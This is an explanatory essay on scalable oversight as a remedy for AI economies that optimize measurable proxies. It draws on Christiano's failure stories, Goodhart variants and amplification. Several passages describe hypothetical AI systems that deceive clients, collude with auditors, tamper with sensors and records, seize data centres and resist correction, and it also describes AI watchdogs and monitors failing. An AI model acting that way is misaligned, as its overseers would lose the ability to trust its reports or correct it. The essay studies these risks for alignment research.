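# Scalable oversight as a remedy for AI economies that optimize measurable proxies

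## An economy that optimizes what it can measure

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot judge unaided. Most of its methods use other AI systems to help. For instance, an assistant splits a hard question into parts that a person can check, or two models argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge. Definitions vary slightly. Dario Amodei and colleagues, who brought the term into wide use in 2016, meant the problem of making limited human oversight sufficient to align AI models during training. Samuel Bowman and colleagues in 2022 meant the supervision of systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives both definitions and reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. Researchers now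 often describe the aim more simply as finding protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one, as in *Confirmation bias* (2025).

Some researchers see scalable oversight as a remedy for a kind of catastrophe that could happen without any malicious AI. In this scenario, AI systems run most firms and public institutions, and each pursues a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. Police departments pursue low reported crime instead of safety, and companies pursue profit instead of value to their customers. In such a proxy-optimizing economy, AI systems pursue these proxies more effectively than people can correct them. If the problem is that nobody gave each system the right target, then better ways of judging what the systems do should help. Researchers disagree about whether that would be enough, partly because they disagree about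 what kind of failure this is.

The two best-known descriptions of an economy that optimizes what it can measure come from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop amplification, one of the main oversight methods.

### Proxies that come apart

In March 2019, Paul Christiano posted the essay *What failure looks like* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. He set out to replace the usual picture of AI catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious system surprises its creators and quickly takes over. The first of the essay's two parts is about proxies.

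Suppose a campaign wants Bob to vote for Alice. It can try many persuasion strategies and keep the ones that work, or it can build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and search for actions that lead the model to predict a vote for Alice. Both techniques are powerful for any goal that someone can measure easily and soon. Now suppose someone wants to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, that is, whether her election would help bring about the kind of society he wants. Trial and error is of little use here. The result, if anyone could recognise it, would emerge over years, mixed up with everything else that happened. Bob's report that he felt well advised would not settle the matter either, because a skilled persuader could produce that too. The helper has to understand why a piece of advice would serve Bob, and needs the same understanding to learn anything useful from later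 data.

Christiano gives several examples of goals that are easier to measure than the ones they stand in for: raising people's reported life satisfaction rather than helping them live well, making them feel less uncertain rather than adding to their knowledge, and increasing their wealth on paper rather than their real control over resources. People already find the measurable goals easier to pursue. Machine learning widens the gap by letting them try a huge number of strategies and search very large spaces of possible actions, and it reinforces habits that institutions already have. Human deliberation about the future still has considerable influence, but it loses ground to reasoning refined by trial and error.

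People would try to harness this optimization by choosing proxies for what they care about. Christiano expects four of these proxies to diverge from what people care about, as follows.

| Who | The proxy | What eventually pushes the proxy up |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | Profit, as a sign of value delivered to consumers | Manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft |
| Investors | Shares in ever more profitable firms, as a means of affecting the world | Advisers who manipulate investors into thinking that they have had an effect |
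| Law enforcement | Fewer complaints and a stronger reported sense of security | A false sense of security, hidden failures, suppressed complaints, coercion of citizens |
| Legislators | Laws that seem to address real problems and help constituents | Weakening people's ability to perceive problems, and ever more convincing narratives |

All four proxies work fairly well at first. When cheating is difficult, a firm makes most of its money by selling things people want, so its profit tracks value. This link depends on cheating staying difficult, and a system that searches widely enough for ways to raise profit will find some that do not involve pleasing the customer.

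When a proxy breaks, the natural response is to fix it, and Christiano grants that this works for a while. People improve the measure and add restrictions that rule out the latest abuse. Suppose a city's automated police force has learned to discourage complaints. The council stops counting complaints and commissions an independent survey of residents. The police system then learns to influence how residents answer surveys, the council adds hospital records, and so on. Eventually designing the next measure becomes too hard for the council's staff, so they hand the job to an AI system. That system must also learn by trial and error, and someone must judge it by something measurable, perhaps over a longer period, so the same problem recurs. By then large repairs are also harder to make, because millions of optimizers, each pursuing its own simple goal, push against any change that would lower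 their scores.

Christiano's scenario, which he calls "going out with a whimper," has no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People do get richer for a while. Many vaguely sense that something is off, and populist movements push for reform without knowing what to change. A state that stops the process falls behind economically and militarily. Educated people stay divided because the forces taking control look much like corporate lobbying or the usual difficulty of getting officials to act for the public, and because people can fairly ask whether the machines' goals are worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

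Tobias Baumann, commenting on the post, asked why advanced AI should make the problem worse, when human organizations already optimize what is easy to measure and a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano answered that "machine learning" largely means a few techniques, which either try many things and do more of what works or consider many options and choose the one they predict will work. He agreed that AI does not necessarily have a particular talent for easily measured goals. The story therefore depends on AI that learns from a score, and on people failing to find a better source for that score. He added that getting past the limitation requires, in some real sense, "solving alignment".

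Others doubted that the world would stay in this condition for long. Rohin Shah expected even Part I to resolve itself by default, because people with powerful AI systems would naturally use them to improve human reasoning. Carl Shulman thought the middle ground was unstable. If people had fairly aligned AI, he argued, they would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo things like manipulation by click-maximizing algorithms. Without that ability, they would lose control almost completely. Christiano partly agreed. His median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, and he said the period in Part I might look brief to an onlooker, perhaps about a year before outright takeover. He focused on this period because he thought it was people's last chance to change the outcome.

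### Outer, inner and intent alignment

The failure described in Part II of the 2019 essay has a different cause, and much of the field's vocabulary comes from this difference. Developers train a machine-learning system by scoring what it does and adjusting it toward whatever scores better. Christiano worries that this process may produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such a system would also score well, because pleasing the trainers is a good way to gain influence, but it might turn on them once it no longer needed their approval.

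In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2019) gave the two ways training can go wrong their standard names. They use "base objective" for the objective that developers train a system on. The trained system may itself search for actions that serve some objective, which they call the mesa-objective. The outer alignment problem is to make the base objective match what the programmers intended, and the inner alignment problem is to make the mesa-objective match the base objective. In the police example, outer misalignment means the city wanted safety but trained its system to lower the number of reported crimes. Inner misalignment means the system ended up pursuing something other than low reported crime, such as its own continued operation. The two can occur together. Part I is mostly about outer misalignment, and Christiano wrote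 beneath it that he would worry about an AI killing everyone only because of inner failures.

Christiano prefers a third notion, which does not divide the problem in two. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) he calls an AI system aligned with its operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Other writers call this intent alignment and call H the principal, meaning the person, firm or state on whose behalf a system acts. The definition concerns motive, not competence, so an aligned system can still misread an instruction, miss a side effect or even build an unaligned AI by mistake. Christiano compares the system to a human assistant who is doing their best. If the assistant buys apples because they believe H likes them, when H prefers oranges, the assistant is still aligned. An aligned system would also try to find out what H wants, weighing the importance of the choice against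 the annoyance to H of being asked.

Christiano calls the definition extremely imprecise. Nobody knows exactly how to apply "trying" to a machine. The training objective alone isn't enough to tell what a system is trying to do, since evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, yet most people are not trying to maximize it. He finds "what H wants" even harder to make precise. For the economy described in Part I, however, even the rough definition is useful, because it distinguishes a system that suppresses complaints while it can tell that the mayor wants safe streets from an assistant that buys the wrong fruit by mistake.

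### Records that look good

In April 2021, Christiano published a second, more detailed account, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. Andrew Critch, another safety researcher, had just posted a similar story about a "production web" of automated companies, which prompted Christiano to release his own. He did not offer it as a forecast. Compared with what he expects, alignment in the story is somewhat harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He guesses that the story falls at about the 10th to 20th percentile on each count.

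The scenario opens with a boom in which AI systems run factories, warehouses, shipping and construction, then design the factories and the robots in them, while automated finance pays for more. At first the people involved understand what is happening and make a great deal of money. Later, nobody can say why one robot design is better than another, and arguments for an investment rest on alien-sounding claims about where the economy will go in the next six months. So people begin to judge by results. Amazon pays its shareholders, consumers like the products, bank balances go up, and American cities stay safe in war games.

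Judging AI systems by results leads to some embarrassing early failures, in which each system does well on whatever its evaluators are looking at. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and the investment looks excellent until the client tries to withdraw the money. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and reports an excellent fourth quarter with no revenue behind it. In a war game, defending drones let the enemy take a city on the condition that the enemy also corrupts the city's communications so that all seems well.

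These failures are easy to repair. Trainers stop scoring the adviser on this month's balance and wait to see how the investment turns out. If the fund proves fraudulent, the adviser receives a large penalty, and there are enough examples of fraud for the models to learn to avoid plans that someone will eventually recognise as fraud. Trainers also replace the original audits with corrected ones, attach a penalty, and use satellites to check the city's communications. With a longer window of evaluation, the models learn to treat early indicators only as clues to a later verdict. But that verdict is still a human judgment of how things look, so the systems now try to ensure that nothing will seem wrong next year either.

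People go on strengthening the measures. They audit the auditors, put cameras in the auditors' offices and watch each camera with a hundred others. When drones become able to steal, kidnap and extort without being traced to an owner, new rules and surveillance make attacks attributable, and AI systems everywhere learn that hurting people brings a penalty. The new rules and surveillance keep people safe, but they depend on bookkeeping that other AI systems built and maintain and that no human follows. People can also tell that treaties between states more or less work, since nobody is dying, but no one understands what the treaties do.

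People could still shut the machinery down at this stage, and many are frightened enough to want to. They don't, because a country that stopped alone would become militarily irrelevant, and its own AI systems can give it good forecasts of what would happen if China carried on. Meanwhile, people have beautiful new homes, great products and better education, and they are healthier and happier in every way they can measure.

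For some time AI watchdogs help. They explain why a particular charge in the accounts is part of a growing danger, and people act on the warnings. But developers train watchdogs to find frightening things, and they can always find one. As the world grows harder to understand, people can no longer tell sound warnings from empty ones, and they grow numb to them all. When people investigate, ordinary AI auditors report no problem, while auditors trained to be sceptical always report one but cannot demonstrate it in terms a person would follow. Engineers who take a factory apart find components they cannot understand. They can tell whether it makes household goods or weapons only by asking another AI system, which earlier training has shaped to keep trouble from arising.

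Then the reporting system fails without any report recording it. The machines that built the sensors have planted security weaknesses in them. Other machines disrupt communications, or destroy sensors too quickly for anyone to notice. They seize data centres, replace the training data with images of perfect news, and stop or kill the people who try to intervene. The systems have then achieved their goal, a record without a single bad entry, while humans are dead or have lost all power. Christiano's explanation of why nobody prevents this is similar to the one for the failed repairs in the 2019 account. AI systems can improve sensors only by metrics that people can already measure. To extend those metrics to a new danger, a person has to anticipate it by thinking about it, and that has become hopelessly slow compared with everything else.

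The seizure of cameras in the 2021 story is more overt than the failures Christiano considered likeliest in 2019. When Shulman raised sensor tampering that year, Christiano replied that people would manage to avoid it in those cases, because most ways of corrupting a sensor pass through intermediate stages where a weaker AI could spot hints of it. He expected this defence to fail eventually, but late. The 2021 story begins after the defence has held for a long time and continues until it fails.

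The "(outer)" in the title marks Christiano's assumption that every model generalizes "correctly", meaning that in new situations it keeps trying to make things look good to an improved version of human judgment. He considers this one of the least realistic parts of the story. A model might instead care only about receiving a good score, and then it would need to seize only the hardware it runs on. Or it might have some unrelated goal and behave well in training to gain power later. Such a model would have no reason to fake the records, only to stop people from taking back the resources it controls. Christiano thinks both variants end in much the same way, usually sooner, and that they leave more openings for a technical solution but make extra sensors far less useful. The version he tells makes measurement the whole problem, so it is the one most favourable to a remedy that works by measuring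 better.

When Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, asked why the researchers in Christiano's story do not use debate between AI systems to improve alignment, Christiano replied that they do, and that the AI systems in the story are products of such methods or better ones. He assumes in the story that these methods fall short. He allows that a lot would depend on how well people used AI to help with alignment during the transition, and on how fast the transition happened. The story centres on a transition of about three years, and he thinks it would be significantly less frightening if it were much slower, because people would have time to solve the problems.

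### What difference the category makes

One could interpret all of this without considering any single machine's motives. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe (2019) had proposed a vocabulary for doing so in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a month before Christiano's first essay. Policy discussion at the time divided AI risks into misuse, where somebody uses the technology to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both categories focus on one agent, such as a criminal or a careless engineer, who could have prevented the harm by acting differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add structural risk, which comes from the incentives and interactions among many actors. Their test is whether changing one agent's behaviour would have much effect on the level of risk, and in many situations it would not. They compare studying structural risk to asking what made a slope so steep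 instead of what set off the avalanche.

Their clearest case is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had turned the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Better engineering might have helped, but the pressure to take risks would have remained.

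*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) points out that almost any accident or misuse also has structural causes, so anyone who reserves the label "structural risk" for cases where structure matters most should say so and expect vague boundaries. The post treats structural risk as essentially the idea behind Critch's "robust agent-agnostic process", a process that continues no matter which agents carry out its steps.

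In a comment on Christiano's 2019 essay, Wei Dai listed other ways in which AI might go badly. One was AI-powered persuasion so strong that it makes everyone effectively insane. Another was an economy whose AI-managed companies keep merging, because AI systems don't have the coordination problems humans have, until one system controls everything and turns on its owners. Christiano classed the merging economy as a risk factor that compounds his own story, and persuasion as a separate problem that has nothing to do with intent alignment as such. Dai would have reversed the two, because mass persuasion looked to him like an extreme case of getting what one can measure, and the merging companies like a problem that would survive a full solution to intent alignment. He asked what followed from putting a risk in one category or the other, and whether anyone should do anything differently, but Christiano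 did not reply.

The work needed in an economy of proxy-optimizers depends on whether the problem is misalignment or structural risk. If the economy is a collection of misaligned systems, each doing what its principal would reject if the principal understood it, the work is on oversight, which means finding out what the adviser knows about the Ponzi scheme before the money is gone and training it on that. If the economy is a structural risk, improving the adviser at one bank leaves the rest of the system running, so the work is on incentives and institutions, such as liability rules, competent regulators and agreements between states. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue for this second kind of work and want social scientists and historians to take part. Christiano's 2021 story has examples of both problems. The Ponzi scheme is a case of one machine deceiving one client, while the factories keep running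 because people who would like to stop them are afraid that the Chinese will not stop theirs.

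## The argument from missing measurements to better oversight

In Christiano's 2021 story, the financial adviser gets away with the Ponzi scheme because its trainers can see the client's balance but not the fraud. If most of the harm in a proxy-optimizing economy happens this way, the natural response is to help the trainers see more, which scalable oversight tries to do. The conclusion that scalable oversight would prevent the catastrophe depends on five premises.

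1. The harm arises because developers train AI systems, and buyers choose them, on what unaided people can judge. If it has another source, such as rivalry between owners who know exactly what their systems do, better judgement leaves it where it was.
2. AI assistance can extend what people can judge. If it cannot, assistants make people more confident without making them more accurate, and a persuasive explanation becomes one more proxy.
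3. Systems that developers train on this extended signal come to pursue it. If they don't, the problem is inner misalignment, and a system may earn excellent scores from excellent judges while it pursues something else.
4. Developers and users adopt the methods. If they don't, perhaps because oversight is slow or expensive, the overseen systems lose customers to the others.
5. An economy of well-overseen systems turns out well. If this is false, every system might do just what its principal wants, and the principals together might still produce a result that none of them wants, or one that ruins people whom no system serves.

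The argument needs all five claims to be true. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true and they were independent, the conclusion would have about a one in three chance. Oversight might still do a lot of good if one of the claims were false, but it would not be enough to prevent the catastrophe. Experiments can test whether assistance extends people's judgement. A mathematical argument supports the claim that missing measurements cause the harm, but many critics dispute that claim.

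### What an incomplete score leaves out

The mathematical argument comes from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). The paper describes the state of the world by L attributes, and a principal's utility, U, rises with each one. A constraint represents limited resources and forces trade-offs between attributes, each of which has a minimum value. Nobody can write down everything they care about, so the principal gives the system a proxy that depends on only J < L of the attributes. The system then improves the proxy step by step, as far as resources allow.

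Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were above that value, the system could lower it slightly without reducing the proxy and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy does count. This would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

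Suppose a city's automated police force has twelve hours of staff time to divide between answering emergency calls (a hours), solving burglaries (b hours) and looking after victims (c hours). The value to residents is V = √a + √b + √c, so each extra hour on a task adds less than the one before. If the council scores only the calls, the force spends all twelve hours on them, and V is √12, or 3.46. If the council scores calls and burglaries, the force spends six hours on each, and V is 4.90. If it scores all three, the force spends four hours on each, and V is 6, so each added measurement makes residents better off.

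This depends on the hours being interchangeable. Suppose that four of the hours belong to telephone operators, who can only take calls, and that detectives habitually split the other eight evenly between burglaries and victims. A system that the council scores on calls gains nothing by reallocating the detectives' time, so V is already 6. If the council then starts to measure burglaries too, the system moves all eight detective hours to burglaries, leaving none for victims, and V falls to √4 + √8, or about 4.83.

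| What the council scores | V if all twelve hours are interchangeable | V if four belong to operators and eight to detectives |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 3.46 | 6 |
| Calls and burglaries | 4.90 | 4.83 |
| Calls, burglaries and victims | 6 | 6 |

With separate budgets, a council that improves its measurements halfway does worse than one that leaves them alone. The multitask model of incentives in economics describes a similar effect, in which workers neglect whatever their pay does not depend on. A scalable oversight method that makes some kinds of work easier to judge can likewise draw effort away from related kinds that remain as hard to judge as before. The separate budgets protect the victims only while they stay separate. A capable system that the council scores on calls alone might find a way to retrain the detectives as operators, and V would then return to 3.46.

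Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that an attribute at its minimum is not always a disaster, and they look for the condition under which it becomes one. Their condition is that, for any level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact. Roughly, this means that anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction eventually reaches a state that is either infeasible or worse than the chosen level. The condition holds exactly when optimizing any incomplete proxy can push utility below any level, however bad, provided that the minimum of some missing attribute is low enough. In their example, the designers of a recommender system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but can put only two of these in the proxy. Whichever two they pick, utility eventually drops below its starting point. With revenue and engagement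 quality, it rises first, then levels off and falls.

The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition. It is too weak because the theorem guarantees harm only if the floor is low enough, and it may not be. If the police force starts with only one hour on each task, V is 3, and scoring calls alone raises it to 3.46 even though burglaries and victims get nothing. It is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, and there may well be a limit to how bad things can get. V in the police example can't fall below zero, so it fails the condition, yet scoring calls alone cuts it from 6 to 3.46.

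Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance holds if every best feasible state keeps at least one of the missing attributes above its floor. Maximizing the proxy then never reaches a best state. Actual Balance, a stronger condition, holds if some missing attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor would be worse than today. Maximizing the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. The police force that divides its interchangeable hours evenly meets Actual Balance, since V can be at most 4.90 without any work on burglaries, but the nearly idle force does not. So the harm in Christiano's economy requires that the world now does reasonably well on something nobody measures. This seems true of most things people worry about losing, although the result concerns only the long run and doesn't show how soon the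 decline begins.

Neth also works out when better measurement is worth its cost. The loss from using a proxy is the best achievable value minus the value that the proxy leads to. For a council that scores only calls, the loss is 6 − 3.46 = 2.54, so measuring everything is worthwhile if it costs less than 2.54.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies for when people can't measure everything at once. People can forbid the system to change any attribute that the proxy omits, or they can keep revising the proxy, and the two work best together. Suppose the force spends nine hours on calls, two on burglaries and one on victims, so that V is 5.41. An extra hour now does least good on calls and most good on victims, so the council scores those two and freezes the time for burglaries. The force moves to five, two and five hours, and V rises to 5.89. Next the council scores calls and burglaries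 and freezes the time for victims, which brings V to 5.98. Under their assumptions, repeating this leads to the best state. But people must be able to change the proxy whenever they like, and the system must not change the world much faster than they can react, and neither condition holds in Christiano's stories.

Neth objects, more basically, that people can't choose the next proxy without knowing how much an extra hour is worth on every task, and if they could measure that, they would hardly need a proxy. Neth more modestly suggests running the best proxy available, stopping when things get worse, and trying to build a better one. This requires only a sense of whether things are improving. Even that can be hard to get, because a proxy's effects may appear slowly and something else may have caused the change. The case for scalable oversight is most plausible here, because assistants that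 could tell a council whether residents' lives were getting better or worse, even without measuring by how much, would be enough to make this strategy workable.

### Which Goodhart effects better measurement can reduce

The attribute model covers only proxies that leave something out. A proxy can also include the right things and still fail once people optimize it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls this a Goodhart effect, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. The paper describes four variants, and better measurement helps with some more than others.

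Regressional Goodhart comes from noise: if a score equals true quality plus random error, picking the highest scorers partly means picking the luckiest. Suppose quality and error both follow a bell curve and vary equally. Factories that score ten points above average are then only five points better in quality, on average. Halving the typical size of the error raises the five to eight. More accurate measurement shrinks the effect, but Manheim and Garrabrant say nothing can remove it while the measure is inexact. It is also the least worrying variant for an economy, because factories with high scores are still better on average than the rest.

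Extremal Goodhart happens when optimization pushes the world into a region where the old relationship between a measure and its goal no longer holds. Wind gauges may read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for, so a rule that links measured wind to damage fails in the worst storms. More data sometimes helps, because the rule was too simple and came from too narrow a range of observations. In other cases, the world works differently outside that range and nobody has any data from there. AI assistance could be most useful in these cases if it allowed people to judge a kind of factory or treaty they had never seen, but people would also find the assistant hardest to check there.

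In causal Goodhart, someone acts on the measure in a way that weakens or breaks its link with the goal. A teacher who trains pupils in general test technique raises their scores on two tests but weakens the connection between those scores. A teacher who alters the marks breaks their connection with learning altogether. A more precise test would not help in either case, but it would help to know how the scores come about or to score something closer to what pupils have learned.

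Adversarial Goodhart requires someone else with different goals. The standard example, which may be a legend, is a reward that the British authorities in colonial India offered for dead cobras. People bred cobras to collect it, and there were more snakes than before. Officials who learned to recognise bred snakes would have stopped that trick, and the breeders would have looked for another. Better measurement works against an opponent only while the overseers learn faster than the opponent does, and in Christiano's account of the police and the surveys, people fail to keep up. The variants can also combine. Inspectors who pick suppliers by a noisy score face regressional Goodhart, and suppliers who discover what causes the noise can exploit it, which adds adversarial Goodhart.

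Not every proxy is dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the four variants to conclude only that a correlation under ordinary conditions doesn't show that maximizing the measure maximizes the target, so someone has to test the measure under the optimization pressure it will face. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats the goal as the proxy plus a discrepancy and sorts the outcomes of stronger optimization. In the strong case, the goal gets worse on average as the proxy rises. In the weak case, the two become uncorrelated, so further optimization achieves nothing. In a third case, with no Goodhart effect, the proxy remains informative and the goal reaches its maximum.

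According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the effect of optimizing a proxy depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the proxy and the goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. In the worst case, the expected value of the goal falls without limit. The average error of an assisted judge is therefore probably the wrong measure of oversight. An assistant that corrects a thousand small misjudgements but misses one huge one may offer no protection, because a strong optimizer searches for the huge one.

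Small errors in a proxy can also be serious, depending on where they occur. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent can either remain at an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a means, or go on to a terminal goal with a large reward, M. After reaching the terminal goal, the agent spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it has another chance. The proxy is correct except that it gives a reward of M/20 for each period at the instrumental goal. If M is large and the wait is long enough, the agent gets more reward by staying there forever, so it never reaches the terminal goal its designers wanted. The same mistake could occur in an economy that gives companies a small reward for holding money.

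A recent result suggests a limit on what better measurement can achieve by itself. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies fixed objectives that score only outcomes, regardless of how the system brought them about. Its baseline for safety is a useless system, such as a robot with an untrained controller that falls over and lies there without helping or hurting anyone. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable system that maximizes a slightly wrong objective does worse than this baseline. The paper measures, in bits, how much information about what people want the designer must communicate to avoid this, and argues that the amount is impractically large. The result covers reward models trained on human comparisons, which much of current training uses. The alternative is to limit capability, and the paper shows that the right limit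 gives results that are valuable as well as safe.

Oversight could avoid this result because the theorem concerns a fixed objective, and overseers could keep revising theirs. They could also judge the system's actions directly, as developers do when they train a model to imitate people. Marklund and colleagues call this a deontological objective, but they think the great promise of superintelligent systems is doing things people don't know how to do, which relies on scoring outcomes. The result is therefore a bigger problem for plans that fix the measurements once and leave the system to run than for plans that include continued oversight.

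### Would people leave a bad measure in place?

Many critics of Christiano's scenario can accept all this mathematics but doubt that people would leave a bad proxy in place long enough to do the damage.

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a post on LessWrong, cites a historical precedent against the claim that machine learning will widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. George Dantzig, who invented the simplex algorithm for optimization problems in the late 1940s, once used it to plan his own diet. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list, and the next plan had 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he gave up and ate sensibly. Meanwhile, he and his contemporaries used the same algorithm to great effect on problems it suited. This is a fair point about tools whose failures anyone can see. But Dantzig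 could recognize a bad diet, and he had no rivals who gained by following one. The premise that harm comes from what unaided people can't judge concerns cases where people can't recognize a bad result and rivals gain by pursuing it.

Rohin Shah accepts that measurements are missing but expects the gap to close by default, because people will use powerful AI to improve their own reasoning. His argument takes for granted that AI can extend human judgement, so it disputes the need for a special effort more than it disputes scalable oversight. Whether it holds depends on how developers train the AI advisers. If they reward an adviser when users feel that they understand things better, users will feel that way whether or not it is true. The watchdogs in Christiano's 2021 story fail for much the same reason.

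YouTube is a more recent precedent than Dantzig. Its recommendation algorithm first maximized clicks, and the company later modified it to learn from human feedback. The company replaced the old proxy despite a strong commercial interest in it, which is some evidence that people can repair proxies after deploying them. It is weaker evidence that the repairs will keep working, because the feedback also concerns something that viewers can judge unaided.

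Sam Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, gives the fullest reply to the idea that people will simply fix things. Clarke argues that five mechanisms could lock in an economy of proxy-optimizers:

- Competition gives each actor a short-term reason to use the proxy. A police chief who stops using a biased but cheap predictive system, and spends the money on thinking about fairness, may see reported crime go up and lose the job.
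- Influential people who profit from the systems oppose regulation. Facebook spent $17 million on lobbying the US government in 2019, when regulators were trying to respond to its handling of user data and misinformation.
- People really can't tell whether things are going badly, because every number is good and the complaint is only a vague sense that something is wrong.
- Society comes to depend on the systems and loses the skills to replace them. Clarke compares this to finding out that electricity will make the long-run future worse. People would probably look for modifications and question the research before they gave up electricity.
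- The systems oppose correction, either by manipulating what people see or by acting against attempts to change their objectives.

Clarke finds a historical precedent for each of the five mechanisms. The colonisation of New Zealand is the closest parallel. Each Māori tribe had good reason to sell land for guns and metal tools, since the Musket Wars devastated the tribes without guns. Trade made the Māori richer at first, and around 540 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi. But the British paid very little for the land, buying over 30 percent of the country in 1848 for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Once established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war. Shah singled out this comparison as surprisingly close to how he would expect such a failure to go.

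Shah also questioned some of the evidence. He wasn't sure that people who thought it over would prefer more crime, higher costs and only human bias to less crime, lower costs and a biased algorithm. Clarke granted that an algorithm with a crude goal can sometimes be better than people with a wrong one, but said its use might still set a precedent.

Clarke and Shah also disagreed about how easily people could catch a machine that corrupts its own measurements. Clarke's example is CompStat, the system that American police departments use to track crime and decide promotions. In one year New York's reported crime was down by 80 percent, while officers in interviews put the real drop at about 40 percent. Clarke takes these figures from a podcast, so they are only rough. People eventually discovered the misreporting, but Clarke fears they might not discover similar misreporting by a machine. Shah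 answered that machine-learning systems are far easier to inspect than people, though a single system that replaced a whole institution would probably be harder to understand than the institution. Another commenter, Ofer, objected that people can more easily find out why a newspaper editor put a story on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed somebody a post.

Other critics accept that the scenario could happen but deny that it would be a catastrophe unless the AI systems sought power. Going through Clarke's list, they argue that competition and ambiguity are real problems, but that there is no reason to expect them to be much worse in several hundred years than they are now. If the worry about lobbying is that the companies that control AI have bad values, then work on intent alignment is not the obvious remedy. Dependence on AI does no lasting harm if people can still repair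 the AI they depend on. The remaining worry is that systems will resist correction, which is the ordinary worry about power-seeking AI. Christiano largely agrees. He has said he regards the catastrophic versions of his first story as a kind of misaligned power-seeking, which he thinks is the main way the problem gets locked in. Without it, the difficulty of using AI for things like better government would be a missed opportunity, comparable to the failures of the education system.

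Others answer that AI systems could gain power without any of them planning to. If companies use large numbers of AI systems to make money, the systems that increase their own control by deceiving people will tend to earn more, and owners will run more of them, just as markets favour profitable companies. This argument depends entirely on selection by what people can measure, so it supports the diagnosis behind scalable oversight.

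If the critics are right, however, overseers have a narrower job than measuring everything people value. They need to catch systems that corrupt records or obstruct repairs, so that people can go on replacing bad proxies as YouTube did. These systems may be hard to distinguish from ordinary ones. Clarke imagines an automated police force whose only goal is to have few complaints by the end of the day. It has no long-term plans and would not run a campaign to persuade the public that complaining is useless, but it might still offer better protection to people who don't complain.

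Clarke also suspects, in a footnote, that the scenario could happen even after researchers satisfactorily solve intent alignment, but doesn't explain why. One possible reason, based on the list of mechanisms, is that a police chief who fears losing their job, or a company that lobbies against regulation, would have the same incentives even if all their systems did exactly what they asked.

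## How amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate extend human judgement

An overseer has to look past the complaint figures to know whether an automated police force protects quiet residents as well as those who complain. The same difficulty arises in business, for example when a supermarket chain lets an AI system set prices that change by the hour and from shop to shop. The chain can see the effect on profit within weeks. Judging whether the pricing policy leaves customers better off is much harder, because that depends on what millions of people would otherwise have paid, whether packets have shrunk, whether shoppers have given up comparing such changeable prices, and whether the grocer down the road survives. The chain could ask customers how satisfied they are, but the pricing system could learn to influence their answers, as the police system did with its survey of residents.

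Amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate all help a person with questions like this one, then use the person's improved judgement to train the system.

### Amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, start iterated amplification with a person and a model that knows almost nothing, and repeat these steps:

1. The person takes a question and writes sub-questions whose answers would help.
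2. Copies of the model answer the sub-questions.
3. The person combines those answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train the model to give that combined answer straight away, a step that researchers call distillation.
5. The person goes back to step 1 with the improved model as an assistant.

At first the copies of the model answer at random, so the person works alone and can answer only easy questions. The model learns to imitate those answers. Once the copies can handle easy questions, the person can use their help to answer slightly harder ones, and so on. Developers also train a second model to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, so that the person doesn't have to work through every training example. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a person who answers questions with access to a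 model M. The method is to repeatedly train M to imitate Amp(M).

For the pricing policy, the person might start with ten sub-questions, such as how the average weekly bill will change, which households will pay more and whether quality will fall. Each of these splits into ten more, and each of those into another ten. Christiano and colleagues sketch a similar tree for comparing two designs for a public transport system, which runs from usefulness, cost and risk down to details like how often the service will be unavailable. Anyone can check the questions at the bottom of the pricing tree, such as whether a 500-gram packet of cereal now holds 450 grams at the same price. Working through the whole tree takes 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 judgements.

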